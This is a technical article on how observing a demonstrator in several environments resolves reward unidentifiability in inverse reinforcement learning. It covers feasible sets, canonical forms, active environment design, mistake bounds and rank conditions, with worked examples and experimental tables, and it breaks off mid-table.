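# Resolving reward unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning through multiple environments

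## Why behaviour in one environment leaves the reward undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. It is useful when people can show a goal more easily than they can describe it, as in driving, or when nobody can ask, as with a psychologist's mouse in a maze.

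Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimises. In the 1970s, economists studied versions of the problem to recover utility functions from choices. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that the problem is ill-posed because behaviour in one environment usually fits infinitely many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed removing the part of this ambiguity that matters by watching the same individual in several environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a sequence of different tasks.

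### Rewards, policies and optimal behaviour

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) can be in, and a set of actions. The dynamics give the probability of moving to each state, which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step it is delayed. The model also has a reward function R. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, so the demonstrator receives R(s) on arriving in state s, and with d states R is a list of d numbers. They call everything except the reward the environment. Their argument depends on this separation because they vary the environment and hold the reward fixed.

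A policy π specifies which action to take in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward from any starting state, and more than one policy can be optimal. The learner is the system that infers the reward R from the environment and the policy.

Copying the policy would be simpler than inferring the reward, but a policy fits only the environment it came from. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Cao and colleagues connect the point to Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting, which argues that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a forecast for new circumstances must be based on the incentives behind those rules.

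Much of the later theory replaces the perfect demonstrator with a noisily optimal one, who takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

where Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking a in s and then carrying on in the same way, including a bonus for randomness. Better actions are more likely, λ sets the amount of noise, and as λ falls to zero the demonstrator becomes optimal in the ordinary sense.

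### Ng and Russell's condition

For an optimal demonstrator, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit. A policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is a d × d table whose row s lists the probabilities of each next state when the demonstrator takes action a in state s. P_π is the corresponding table for the policy, with row s taken from the table of the action π prescribes in s. I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which counts present and future visits to each state, discounting later ones. Multiplying it by R therefore gives the value of arriving in each state and following π afterwards. Multiplying those values by P_a gives the value of taking action a once and then returning to π. The inequality holds in every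 row, so no single departure from π is an improvement in any state. By Bellman's principle, no series of departures can then improve on π either, so π is optimal.

A two-state example shows how little behaviour in one environment can reveal about the reward. In each state the demonstrator can stay or switch, and we see it move to state 2 and remain there. This behaviour is optimal exactly when R(2) ≥ R(1), whatever the discount. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, half of the unit square of possible reward pairs is consistent with what we saw.

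In general, each inequality is linear in R, with coefficients fixed by the environment and the policy. The rewards that satisfy one inequality form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The overlap of these half-spaces is the consistent set, the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. It is convex, so any weighted average of two consistent rewards is also consistent. Amin and Singh also keep every R(s) between a lower and an upper limit, which bounds the set and makes it a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in d dimensions. Later work usually calls the consistent set the feasible set, a notion that *Reward Compatibility* (2025) finds implicit in Ng and Russell's paper.

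The set of rewards consistent with the behaviour always includes every constant reward within the limits. Each row of P_π and of P_a sums to 1, so when every state has the same value, both give the same expected value and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Any behaviour is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere. Normalising the rewards does not help much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the paper still has to deal with the uniform reward, which gives every state and action an equal share. If rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, giving one unit for whatever the demonstrator did and nothing for anything else is another degenerate solution.

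All of this assumes that the learner observes the complete policy. Often it observes only trajectories, which are sequences of visited states and the actions taken in them. A reward is then consistent with the observations if at least one policy that matches the observed actions is optimal under it, whatever that policy does in unvisited states. This makes the set of consistent rewards larger. The set also may not be convex, because it is a union of polytopes, one for each way of choosing actions in the unvisited states.

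Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing a single reward from the set that explains the behaviour. Their heuristic favours rewards that make the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one as large as possible, with a penalty on large rewards that pushes the reward in most states towards zero. The choice is easy to compute with linear programming. However, the preference for sparse rewards comes from the algorithm's designer, and nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports it.

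### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Amin and Singh identify three causes of this ambiguity. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, does not change behaviour. Third, the observed behaviour may not be enough to distinguish two rewards that would lead to different choices in other environments. They call the first two representational unidentifiability and the third experimental unidentifiability, which is the only kind that more environments can resolve.

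Two rewards R and R′ on the same states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, for any actions, dynamics and discount. Adding a constant c to every state's reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the demonstrator collects the extra amount whatever it does. Multiplying every reward by a positive number α also leaves them unchanged, because it scales the value of every policy by the same factor. So R and αR + c are equivalent, and choosing between them is like choosing units.

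To compare rewards while ignoring differences in shift and scale, Amin and Singh give each class of equivalent rewards a canonical form. They subtract the smallest reward from every entry, then divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest, so the result runs from 0 to 1. For example, the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1, 2, 3) and then (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Constant rewards, which would require division by zero, all become the zero vector.

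Two rewards are equivalent exactly when their canonical forms match. If the canonical forms differ, the two rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment. Suppose they agree on the best and the worst state but give some state s the values 0.3 and 0.6. In an environment where one action leads to s for certain and the other leads to the best state with probability 0.45 and to the worst otherwise, a demonstrator who values s at 0.3 gambles, while one who values it at 0.6 chooses s. Observing behaviour across environments can therefore, in principle, reveal everything the canonical form fixes, but the rest of the reward never affects behaviour.

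In the two-state case, every non-constant reward in the triangle has the canonical form (0, 1), so a single observation leaves only the constant rewards unresolved. With three states, the form might be (0, r, 1), where r is the position of the middle state between the extremes. One environment can leave r undetermined.

Which changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged depends on how the problem is set up. If the reward may depend on both the current and the next state, potential shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged. Fixing the reward's units from outside rules some changes out. In their 2017 paper, Amin and colleagues do this by adding a known task reward to the demonstrator's unknown reward. For example, a known reward for parking the car might be added to an unknown general concern for other drivers. Doubling the unknown reward would then change how it trades off against the known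 one, so its scale becomes observable. Only a constant shift remains undetermined, and they remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

Any definition of success has to treat constant rewards separately. Amin and Singh count a learner as successful if, for every non-constant true reward, it returns a reward equivalent to the true one. If the true reward is constant, they accept any answer. No learner could meet a stricter definition, because a demonstrator with a constant reward can act exactly like one who cares a great deal about reaching some state. A learner guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to answer "indifferent" to that behaviour, and would then be wrong about the demonstrator who cares. The exemption matters little in practice, since people seldom study a demonstrator whom they believe to want nothing.

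### What a further environment adds

Suppose the learner watches the same demonstrator in a second environment with different dynamics. It obtains a second policy and a second consistent set. If the demonstrator has the same reward and behaves optimally in both environments, the true reward lies in the intersection of the two sets. A third environment adds more inequalities, which can only remove candidates, so the intersection shrinks or stays the same. The constant rewards always remain in it, as does every version of the true reward with a different scale or offset that the limits on R allow.

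Both provisos matter. If the reward changes between environments or the demonstrator makes a mistake, a new inequality can exclude the true reward, and no later observation restores it. The set keeps shrinking even then, so its shrinking does not show that the learner is getting closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues intersect the consistent sets of several imperfect demonstrators in a single environment, and loosen each inequality by a declared allowance for how far that demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. Their guarantees assume that the allowances are large enough to keep the target rewards in the intersection. It is also doubtful whether people behave close enough to optimally for any of this to apply to them.

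Amin and Singh give the example of a grid of squares divided by walls. The demonstrator can step in four directions or stay put, and from every square it takes a shortest path to a square x and stops there. One explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. Another is that a second square, y, carries a smaller reward, and the demonstrator goes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations make the observed policy optimal. A learner biased towards sparse rewards would tend to choose the first and assign no reward to y.

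Moving the walls separates them. In a second maze, the demonstrator's behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In a third, where y is 4 steps away and x is 11, the demonstrator goes to y and stays there. With the discount of 0.8 that Amin and Singh use in their maze simulations, and assuming that no other square carries a reward, walking to x and staying there is worth 0.8¹⁰R(x)/(1 − 0.8) at the start, because the demonstrator collects R(x) on every step from the eleventh onwards. Going to y and staying there is worth 0.8³R(y)/(1 − 0.8). The demonstrator's preference for y therefore shows that R(y) ≥ 0.8⁷R(x), or about 0.21 R(x).

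The first maze sets an upper limit on R(y), because the demonstrator leaves y for x when it could have stayed. If the walk takes k steps, leaving is optimal only if R(y) ≤ 0.8^(k−1)R(x). For a walk of four steps, for example, the limit is about 0.51 R(x). On the canonical scale, where x has reward 1 and the empty squares have 0, the two mazes together would then confine y to the range from 0.21 to 0.51, and further mazes could narrow it. These figures depend on the discount, which the learner has to know. With a discount of 0.9, the same choice between 4 steps and 11 would raise the lower limit on y from 0.21 to 0.48.

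A new environment does not always help, however. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the colour of a cell. Paths through an environment differ in how much of each feature they collect, and the learner can get information there only about the combinations of weights that correspond to these differences. If a second environment has a difference that no combination of those in the first can reproduce, it can rule out a wrong reward that even unlimited feedback in the first would leave possible. They also give an example of two small grids with the same reward but different layouts. Every reward consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with optimal behaviour in the second, but the reverse is not true. A learner that has seen the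 second grid therefore gains from adding the first, while one that has seen the first gains nothing from adding the second.

Researchers had used several environments before 2016, but for a different purpose. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained a route planner for outdoor robots on example paths and tested it on new terrain. The planner's routes followed roads when it was trained on an example that kept to the road, and stayed under cover when it was trained on one that kept to the trees. They noted that inverse reinforcement learning was ill-posed because a zero reward fits every policy. They avoided this problem by aiming only to reproduce behaviour, remaining "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". Any costs that produce the right paths are enough for that aim. Amin and Singh wanted the reward itself,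 either to explain what drives the demonstrator or to use in new settings, so they could not treat the rewards left in the consistent set as interchangeable.

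## Choosing environments to identify the reward

How much a learner can find out about the reward from a new environment depends on which environment it picks. Amin and Singh first considered the most favourable case, in which the learner can choose any dynamics for the states. Such a learner needs few environments to find the canonical form of the reward, because the demonstrator can face a separate choice in every state of a single environment.

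### When the learner can set any dynamics

The algorithm first searches for the best and worst states. The learner pairs the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in the current state or move to its partner. If the demonstrator stays in s when it could move to s′, then R(s) ≥ R(s′), whatever the discount. With d states, one environment holds d/2 pairs, so each observation halves the number of candidates for the best state, and about log₂ d environments leave only one. A similar search finds the worst state, and it can use the same environments if it is limited to the states that lost the first comparison.

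The learner then has the demonstrator choose between each remaining state and a gamble. One action keeps the demonstrator in the state permanently. The other leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α, and the demonstrator then stays there permanently. On the canonical scale, where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the gamble has an expected reward of 1 − α per step. If the demonstrator gambles, then R(s) ≤ 1 − α, and if it stays, then R(s) ≥ 1 − α. Each option gives a constant expected reward from the next step onwards, so the discount again doesn't affect the choice. Economists call this comparison a standard gamble and have used it to measure utility since the 1940s.

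The learner finds the right odds by binary search. It sets α so that the gamble's value falls in the middle of the range of values still possible for the state, and each observation halves that range. Every state can have its own α, so the search runs for all states at once.

Take the reward (1, 2, 3, 4), with the canonical form (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two environments find the extremes. One pairs state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, and the next pairs the winners (2 and 4) and the losers (1 and 3). Four more environments narrow down state 2, whose true value is 1/3:

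| Environment | Chance of the worst state | Value of the gamble | Demonstrator's choice | Range left for state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | gambles | 0 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | stays | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 3/8 | gambles | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 6 | 11/16 | 5/16 | stays | 5/16 to 3/8 |

In the same four environments, state 3 has its own gambles, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, which place its value between 5/8 and 11/16. If the learner uses the midpoint of each range as its estimate, it is wrong by at most 1/32.

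Finding the extremes takes a number of environments proportional to log d, where d is the number of states. Finding the odds takes a number proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the largest error the learner will accept. The total is O(log(d/ε)). With 100 states and an error of 0.01, finding the extremes takes seven environments and finding the odds takes six more.

This fast search cannot recover from a mistake. If the demonstrator wrongly stays put when the learner offers the first gamble for state 2, the search moves to the range above 1/2 and converges on 1/2 instead of 1/3, even if every later choice is correct. The learner's powers are also implausible, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. For example, a psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump to the far corner with probability 11/16.

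### Varying a known task reward

Amin and colleagues showed in 2017 that the learner can get a similar result by varying the known task reward R instead of the dynamics, while the demonstrator's unknown intrinsic reward θ stays the same. For example, a person has different goals when fetching coffee, driving to work and talking to colleagues, but has the same concern for health, money and the law in all three.

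The learner picks a reference state whose intrinsic and task rewards are both zero. In every other state s, the demonstrator can stay for good or go to the reference state, which it can never leave. It stays in s only if the intrinsic reward θ(s) plus the task reward R(s) is at least zero, so the learner can search for θ(s) by varying R(s). Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0 the demonstrator stays, with −0.5 it leaves, and with −0.25 it stays. These three demonstrations place θ(s) between 0.25 and 0.5.

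The search again runs for all states at once, and it reaches an error of ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. Seven are enough for an error of 0.01. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states because the task reward provides the unit of measurement, so the learner no longer has to find a best and a worst state to measure the others against.

Adding a task reward also makes the scale of the intrinsic reward observable. With a task reward of −0.4 in s, a demonstrator who values s at 0.3 leaves, while one who values every state twice as much stays. In the general proof, θ and θ′ are any two intrinsic rewards that differ by more than a constant shift, and the task reward is −θ′. A demonstrator with reward θ′ is then indifferent between all states, while one with reward θ still prefers some state to another. An environment that offers a choice between those two states gives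 the two demonstrators different sets of optimal policies.

The method depends on the demonstrator weighing the task reward exactly as the learner assumes. For example, if the task reward is a payment and the demonstrator cares about it half as much as the learner assumes, every estimate of θ will be twice its true value.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

A more realistic learner has a fixed list of environments and can try only some of them. Amin and Singh measure its progress by the volume of the consistent set, which contains the rewards that fit everything it has observed. For each environment, the learner considers every policy the demonstrator might show under the remaining rewards and calculates how much volume the least informative policy would remove. It then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. The method is greedy because it looks only one step ahead.

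Looking one step ahead works well here because observations have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Observing a given policy in a given environment rules out a region of rewards. Earlier observations may already have removed part of that region, so making the same observation later removes the same volume or less.

The best possible strategy for n environments is the one that guarantees the largest reduction in volume. As long as the greedy learner has achieved a smaller reduction, some set of at most n environments would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the reductions that these environments would each achieve alone add up to at least the gap. At least one of them therefore closes at least 1/n of it, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. Each round multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n, so after n·ln(V/ε) rounds it is no larger than ε, where V is the volume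 of all rewards within the limits.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because ε is a volume. The greedy learner may need 46 environments to come within 1% of V of the best strategy for 10 environments. But in 100 dimensions, a cube with 1% of the volume of another has sides 95% as long, so each individual reward could remain almost as uncertain as before. Under the bound, reducing the gap to the volume of a cube with sides a tenth as long may take about 2,300 environments.

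In simulation, the method did much better than this. Amin and Singh used a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner could place walls. One random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In each round, the greedy learner compared 10 random mazes, estimating volumes from 1,000 rewards sampled from the consistent set. Two other learners used random mazes without comparing them. At the end of each round, each learner picked one reward from its consistent set with an extended version of Ng and Russell's heuristic. The error was the largest difference from the true reward in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

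After 25 rounds, the error was 0.27 for the greedy learner and 0.97 for the better of the two random learners. A learner that missed a square worth 1 altogether would have an error close to 1. The greedy learner reached 0.97 after 16 rounds and was still improving at 25, while the random learners seemed to have stopped improving. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the heuristic.

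The comparison between the three learners is fair because they used the same heuristic with the same setting. However, the low absolute errors are partly due to the experiment's design, since the heuristic favors sparse rewards and 94 of the 100 squares had zero reward.

### From volume to performance

Volume treats all uncertainty alike, including uncertainty about states that no sensible policy would visit. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) proposed choosing environments by the learner's expected loss in performance instead. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration, assuming the demonstrator is noisily optimal. For each environment, it finds the best policy given its current beliefs and calculates how far that policy would fall short, on average, of one chosen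 with knowledge of the true reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this expected shortfall is largest.

They tested the rule in mazes with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals. A learner that saw demonstrations in the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator never went anywhere else. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and in another version of the task they still failed after eight rounds.

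Results on simulated robots and a continuous maze were more mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave every method 50 demonstrations and scored it in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the demonstrator's level. In the continuous maze, learning from deliberately chosen environments scored 71, compared with 53 for randomly selected ones and 52 for a single environment. On a swimming robot the scores were 69, 53 and 44. On the two other robots, random selection scored slightly higher than deliberate choice (56 against 52, and 40 against 35), though the differences were within the margin of error. A single environment scored 34 and 16 on those robots. Using several environments helped more reliably than choosing them carefully. On the swimming robot, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, higher than every method that learned a reward.

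Another option is to choose the demonstration that the learner expects to change its beliefs about the reward the most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varying only the starting state. They compared it with an older rule that starts the demonstrator where its actions are hardest to predict. In one grid, the older rule started every demonstration in a "jail" square with no exit. The demonstrator's actions there were completely random, but they had no effect and so carried no information about the reward. In Larian and colleagues' greedy method for teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward picks environments that rule out different wrong answers. Their learners did better in new environments than learners whose teacher chose uniformly at random.

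### Guarantees for noisily optimal demonstrators

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave a guarantee on how many demonstrations a learner needs when it chooses among environments, which none of this later work had done. The learner chooses from a finite set of dynamics and sees trajectories instead of complete policies. The demonstrator is noisily optimal, with a noise level that the learner knows, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is for the learner to lose little value, measured by the demonstrator's true reward, when it acts on its estimate in any of the available environments.

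When the demonstrator is noisy, a small change in the reward slightly changes the probability of each action. An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter behaviour there. Villin and colleagues capture this in a matrix H_P for each dynamics P, the second derivative of the optimal value with respect to the weights. It is zero for changes that leave behaviour in P as it was, such as potential shaping or a different reward in a state that the demonstrator cannot reach. If H_k is the sum of these matrices over the first k rounds, the information gain of P is

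g_k(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖.

g_k(P) is the largest ratio, over all directions in which the weights could change, of the information P would provide to the information the learner has already collected. Once the learner has a reliable estimate, its shortfall in P is at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for all environments. The learner collects its next demonstration in the environment with the largest g_k(P), because that environment would provide the most new information relative to what the learner has, and the guarantee on the learner's shortfall is weakest there.

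The difficulty is that H_P depends on the true reward. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through all the environments until its estimate is good enough to calculate information gains. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the n rounds, and the learner sees a moderate number m of demonstrations per round, its shortfall in any dynamics P, including new ones, is

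Õ(d⋆d_U/(nm)) + O(g⊥(P)B²).

Here Õ hides logarithmic factors, d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the available environments together reveal, and d⋆ is a related quantity that grows as the dynamics become more random. The first term falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, nm. It does not depend on the number of available environments, although the warm-up takes longer when there are more of them. In the second term, g⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on reward directions that no available environment reveals, and B limits the size of the weights. This term measures the experimental unidentifiability that remains however many demonstrations are collected. It is zero for every available environment, and for any other environment it can be reduced only by adding different environments to the available set.

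### What active choice gained in experiments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured each method's worst shortfall over 1,000 new dynamics and averaged it over 20 runs. The 10 dynamics differed from each other about equally in one condition and unevenly in the other, where some were close to the rest and others were isolated. The figures below are these average shortfalls multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

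| Method | Evenly diverse dynamics | Unevenly diverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy imitating demonstrations from several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
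| Learning the reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a copy of the demonstrator's policy in both conditions. This goes against the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which is that rewards transfer better than policies. A learner that has seen only one environment has to guess the undetermined part of the reward, and it acts on that guess when it optimises the reward under new dynamics.

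When the dynamics were evenly diverse, nearly all of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and cycling through them worked almost as well as choosing among them. Choosing mattered when the dynamics differed unevenly. Cycling then barely beat copying from one environment, and choosing by information gain left a shortfall about a third smaller than cycling did.

Choosing environments helped more in mazes. Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, with three goal squares of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same shortfall with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which spent a third of its budget on cycling, caught up after about 60. The warm-up also made results worse in the random problems, so the version of the algorithm with the guarantee is not the best one in practice. Villin and colleagues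 also tried choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations. This was competitive in the random problems but did worse than cycling in the mazes.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut the demonstrator off from every goal, and the active learner often chose them. These mazes reveal nothing about the goals, but they help the learner find out that the ordinary squares have no special value, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all". A noisily optimal demonstrator that cannot reach a goal wanders at random through the open part of the maze. Since it could have favoured some of those squares and did not, the learner can conclude that they are all worth the same. In the jail square of Bajgar and colleagues, by contrast, the demonstrator had no way to show a preference.

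This inference requires the learner to know how noisy the demonstrator is. Otherwise the wandering could come from someone who does prefer some squares but acts very erratically. The known noise level also fixes the scale of the reward, as the known task reward did in 2017. A demonstrator twice as noisy as the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with the assumed noise whose rewards are all half as large. The learner then underestimates the reward and acts too randomly. Villin and colleagues show that for small errors in the assumed noise level, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the error, and that more demonstrations do not remove it. In their main experiments, the demonstrator was a program with exactly the noise level the learner assumed.

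## Learning from environments the learner does not choose

Outside a laboratory, a learner usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also studied a setting in which tasks arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks to make the learner fail. Because the learner cannot search for the reward directly in this setting, the researchers asked how often it will act badly before learning enough.

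### Counting mistakes

Each task combines an environment with a known task reward R, which adds to the demonstrator's unknown intrinsic reward θ. The learner proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible, the demonstrator accepts it and the learner finds out nothing more. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the demonstrator shows what it would have done. Values are discounted averages per step, and θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state, so an ε of 0.1 is a twentieth of that range.

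A policy's value depends only on the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The shares for the d states other than the reference state, whose reward is zero, form a vector x, and the policy's value is (θ + R)·x, the sum of each state's reward times its share. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, feature totals replace the time shares, and the number of mistakes depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

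The learner keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain θ, and acts as if the centre c were the true reward. Suppose it makes a mistake. Let x be the time shares of its own policy and x* those of the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's policy is better by more than ε under the true reward, so (θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The learner's policy looked at least as good under its guess, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting one from the other gives

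(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The task reward cancels, and θ must lie on one known side of a flat boundary through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the half on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

The new ellipsoid takes in some of the discarded region, so its volume does not halve. It shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), which is about 4.4% per mistake when d is 10. But it cannot shrink forever, because no cut removes a reward that is within ε/2 of θ in every state. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and every later one contains a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes to

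2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1,065, a large number for an environment with 11 states. This is a worst case, but an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary sets tasks that each depend on a single state, and picks the task reward so that either choice is equally likely to be right given everything the learner has seen. Each round of d such tasks leads to d/2 mistakes on average and halves the range left for each state. A learner that sets the task rewards itself avoids the factor d by asking about all states at once.

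Complete policies are hard for a demonstrator to provide, so Amin and colleagues also analysed single runs. The demonstrator watches the learner act, objects to any action worse than the best one by more than ε, and takes over from that state, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. A single run depends partly on chance, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut. The bound on mistakes then rises to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

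In both versions the demonstrator has to check everything the learner does. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the demonstrator fails to notice should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable for a learner that only has to satisfy the demonstrator, but it means the bound covers only losses the demonstrator can see.

### Few mistakes without identification

A learner can stop making mistakes without having found the reward. If the same task repeats forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while the ellipsoid stays almost as large as it was. The bound also doesn't limit when mistakes happen. A learner that completes ten thousand similar tasks without an error may still make most of its mistakes later, when the tasks change.

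Amin and colleagues proved that if no possible task could make the learner err, however it breaks ties, then its centre c is within ε of θ in every state. If c were further from θ in some state, a task reward of −c would leave the learner indifferent between all policies while the demonstrator still cared about the choice. The learner cannot tell from its record that no task could make it err.

They also considered a learner that must stay in one environment but can set the task reward. It may be able to find θ, depending on how much the demonstrator can influence there. Suppose every route through a building spends equal time in rooms A and B. Choices between routes can then reveal the sum of the two rooms' rewards but never the difference. To rule this out, the available policies must differ in every direction. Amin and colleagues measure this by putting the time shares of K policies side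 by side in a table, subtracting the average policy and taking the d-th largest singular value, which is the amount of variation in the direction where the policies vary least. They call it the spread. If it is above zero, some sequence of about d²·log(d/ε) task rewards brings the error in every state down to

ε·√((K − 1)/2) / spread,

provided that ties break in a way that exposes the learner's errors. Variation in a known reward can therefore replace variation in the dynamics, as long as the demonstrator has enough control over where it spends its time.

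### One free number per state

Without a task reward to vary, the learner has to rely on differences between environments. A noisily optimal demonstrator makes this easier than an optimal one, because its choice probabilities show by how much it prefers one action to another. But Cao and colleagues proved that even a complete record of these probabilities in one environment leaves one free number for every state. If P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and v is any function of the state, the reward

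r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π, and v(s) is then the long-run value of being in s. With 100 states and 5 actions there are 500 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, and 100 remain free. Behaviour reveals how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction is immediate reward and how much comes from where the action leads.

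Economists had reached the same result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who studied the same model in 2002 as dynamic discrete choice. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the payoff of replacing an engine is part of the model's specification. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise fix an average reward for each state before transferring a reward to another environment. Any fixed value can explain behaviour in the original environment, but predicting behaviour under new dynamics requires the right value, because the new dynamics will not cancel the error from a wrong one.

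### When two environments are enough

In one example, an environment has two states, two actions ("stay" and "switch") that always work, and a discount factor of 0.9. One demonstrator receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 2. Another receives 9 whenever it chooses to switch from state 1, loses 9 whenever it chooses to switch from state 2, and otherwise receives nothing. A reward of 1 per step starting next step is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 now, so the two demonstrators make every choice with the same probabilities.

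If the switch succeeds only with probability p, and otherwise leaves the demonstrator where it is, the two demonstrators behave differently when p is close to zero. The one that wants to be in state 2 is almost indifferent between the actions in state 1, since neither is likely to move it, but the one rewarded for each attempt keeps trying to switch. Changing the discount factor would also distinguish them. At a discount factor of 0.5, the reward of 1 per step from the next step onwards is worth only 1 in total, while switching still gives a reward of 9.

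Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discounts leave only a constant undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that is easy to check. The reward must fit the formula above in both environments, with the state values v in one and v′ in the other. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, and 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The learner can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the table with a block of rows

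( I − γP_a   I − γ′P′_a )

for every action a has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that this many of its columns are independent. The rank can never be 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward changes the values in both environments without affecting behaviour.

In the two-state example, with the same discount γ in both environments, the table is:

| Action | v(1) | v(2) | v′(1) | v′(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
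| Stay in 1 | 1 − γ | 0 | 1 − γ | 0 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | 1 − γ | 0 | 1 − γ |
| Switch from 1 | 1 | −γ | 1 − γ + γp | −γp |
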